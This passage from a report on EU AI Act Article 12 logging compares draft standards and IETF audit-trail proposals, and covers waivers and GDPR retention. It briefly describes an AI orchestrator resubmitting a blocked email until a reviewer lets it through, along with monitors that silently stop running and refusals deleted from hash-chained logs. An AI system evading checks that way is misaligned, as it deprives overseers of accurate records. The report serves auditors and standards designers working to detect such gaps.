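Standards bodies are working on the details that Article 12 omits. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains how two drafts divide the work. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical content, which prEN 18229-1, from the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, fits to the Act. By June 2026, ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 was open for comments.

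Once the Official Journal cites a European standard, a system that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies don't have to use the standard, but many will want that protection. The catalogue entry for prEN 18229-1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. That would leave companies about six months before Article 12 applies to Annex III uses.

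The 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires logging functions to represent events accurately. This covers whether an entry is true when it is written, which many tamper-evident logs do not check. The draft is less strict about later changes, listing checks for completeness and tampering among the things logging "can include". Organisations must identify their integrity requirements, but the draft's general requirements do not prescribe a method, such as a hash chain. The draft also allows, but does not require, components outside the AI system to write logs.

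Some of its documentation duties would help an auditor. The provider must explain how it decided which events to log, justify the accuracy of its timestamps, and specify what happens in a failure, such as the log running out of memory. A company whose log discards entries under heavy load would have to document that. VDE also lists retry attempts and fallback mechanisms among the error details that logs should capture. A record of retries could reveal an orchestrator that resubmits a blocked email until the reviewer lets it through, if the orchestrator treats the block as an error.

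The main weakness is that what gets logged depends on the risks the provider identifies. If a provider never considers that its classifier might silently stop running, it may see no reason to record whether the classifier ran. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is important to log until a system is in use. prEN 18229-1 has a clause on continually reassessing which events to log, which should help if providers take it seriously.

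The European draft also defines an event to include an expected change that did not occur. A reviewer's failure to run when it should have would count, so the "not run" status recommended earlier fits this definition. For Article 12, the draft defines traceability more narrowly, as the ability to reconstruct enough from the logs to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. A log could meet that test without showing which monitor caused a particular rejection.

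The word "integrity" can mislead readers. CEN defines it as accuracy and completeness, but a vendor might offer a hash chain as proof of "log integrity" even though a hash chain can establish neither.

### Drafts at the IETF

Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), and publication does not mean the IETF has approved it. An individual draft expires after six months unless somebody renews or replaces it. When a working group adopts a draft, it agrees to develop it, though the text may still change a great deal.

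The IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on how programs identify themselves to each other, has adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and replaced it with a group draft called AIMS. Employees of companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta wrote the July 2026 version. It describes how to apply existing standards to AI agents and defines no new protocol. AIMS mainly covers identity and permission, but it would help readers of a log identify which agent was behind a request, which was not possible from Railway's records in the PocketOS case.

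*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a specific log format. The IETF lists it as an individual draft that no working group has adopted. Its records are hash-chained and can optionally be signed. The August 2026 revision adds a distinction between self-recording, in which an agent logs its own actions, and independent recording by another component, such as a gateway. Agents with little or no verified identity may record themselves. If an outside authority has confirmed an agent's identity, a separate component should write the records and sign them with its own key.

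Whoever runs the agent may also run the recorder, as in the *Hearsay* experiments, so Sharif is too optimistic in arguing that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter anything.

The revision is more useful on refusals. Under the March version, a company could log a refusal after the fact and still comply, even though such an entry is poor evidence that any check stopped the action. The August version requires companies to record a refused or escalated decision before the action would have run. High-risk systems also need an advance record of every action that changes something outside the system, followed by a second record of the result. Readers have to check which record they are looking at, because "success" in an advance record means only that the agent had permission to proceed.

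The field that marks a record as written in advance is still just the writer's statement. An auditor could test it by comparing an outside timestamp on the record with the gateway's entry for the action. A refused email leaves no delivery entry to compare, so the gateway would also have to log refusals.

A refusal can have several reason codes, so a record could list both the classifier and the reviewer. An optional field identifies the policy or rule that governed the decision, and a company could use it to name the combining rule. Without that field, the codes don't show whether one objection would have been enough for a refusal. Some of the draft's claims about compliance are wrong. It describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard for life-cycle processes and prEN 18229-1 as one for transparency, though both concern logging, and the August revision still gives the old date for Article 12.

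No company has to follow any of these drafts:

| Document | Stage | What would give it more weight |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Publication, and use through the European standard |
| prEN 18229-1 | Open for comments in mid-2026 | Publication, then citation in the Official Journal |
| AIMS | IETF working-group draft | Approval by the group and then by the IETF |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft, expires 19 February 2027 | Adoption by a working group |

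The IETF may form a working group on agent auditing. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* requests a session to discuss a draft charter and lists a common data model for records as one need.

### Approvals and waivers

A log can record every decision a system makes and still omit the human decision that mattered most. In the first version of the email example, the classifier scored the contract 0.74 against a threshold of 0.80. Suppose the company had raised that threshold from 0.50 a month earlier because employees complained about false alarms. Under the old threshold, the classifier would have blocked the email. The log contains the new threshold but not who approved it, what test results they had seen, or whether they meant the change to be temporary.

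*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Ojewale and colleagues, addresses this by linking technical events to governance records such as approvals and waivers, which are permissions to skip a normal requirement. If the company had exempted one law firm from the language-model review, the monitor's entry would read "not run" and cite the waiver as the reason. An auditor could then tell an authorised exception from a bypass. The entry should also contain a hash of the waiver, because otherwise a manager could write a waiver after a leak and backdate it.

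*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that system-level logs are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks. It maintains that many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised, and that a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls can miss all of these. This is a convincing account of what investigators need, but a more doubtful reading of the law, because Article 12 mentions the people involved only for biometric identification, and CEN's definition of traceability concerns how the system functioned.

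### Personal data in the log

A fuller record holds more personal data. The hiring system's log would contain CVs, cover letters and the reviewer's remarks about applicants. Reasoning traces, which the Singapore Consensus companion report advises developers to keep, could add speculation about someone's health or family. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. Companies must therefore keep logs for the Act's minimum of six months and, in effect, determine and justify their own maximum under the GDPR.

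The vagueness of Article 12 makes this harder. Under the GDPR, a person's right to have data erased does not apply where the law requires an organisation to process that data. But Article 12 doesn't require most systems to store the full text of a prompt, so an employer that keeps every cover letter can't rely on the Act alone to refuse an erasure request. It would have to argue that it needs the letters to monitor risk or to defend itself against legal claims.

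Limiting access to a full log reduces the harm it can do while preserving the evidence. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft calls for rules on who may read, write or delete logs. Outsiders may receive logs only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. An employer could let its engineers see scores and error codes but reserve the cover letters for an auditor investigating a complaint. The log should also record each deletion, since someone could delete entries to hide evidence.

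Minimisation is more likely to damage the evidence. If the March email log had omitted recipients for privacy, nobody could have checked most of the emails against policy P-7. Replacing each address with a code would still let reviewers match entries across logs, as long as every log writer uses the same code for the same address and someone trustworthy holds the key. This reduces the privacy risk, but the GDPR still treats coded data as personal when an organisation can link it back to a person, so the organisation's duties under it still apply.

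Sharif takes a stricter approach and bans raw inputs and outputs from the audit record, which contains hashes instead. Companies that need the text must store it in a separate system with its own access controls. This separation would let the employer keep scores, thresholds, verdicts and hashes for several years and delete cover letters after six months. Once the letters were deleted, an auditor could still recompute a rejection from the verdicts but could no longer test the reviewer's stated reasons by rerunning it with a phrase removed.

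Keeping logs for six months may be too short for some harms. A table in CEN's draft bases the retention period on the kind of harm a system could cause. If the harm would be irreversible, the company must keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. A rejected applicant may not suspect discrimination until others report the same experience, which could take years. Keeping every letter that long would be hard to justify, but the employer could keep a random sample, including applicants who passed, and keep records of disputed cases longer.

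Erasure requests raise a further problem for hash-chained logs. The Agent Flight Recorder handles them by destroying encryption keys. Sharif's draft replaces the deleted record with a "tombstone" that keeps the original's identifier, time and hash. The hash stored in the next record doesn't match the altered record, so the verifier has to accept the hash written in the tombstone instead. A dishonest operator could use the same mechanism to remove an embarrassing refusal and cite the GDPR. The tombstone keeps any original signature, but that signature covers the deleted text and can't authenticate the tombstone. An independent recorder should therefore sign each tombstone and keep proof of the erasure request.
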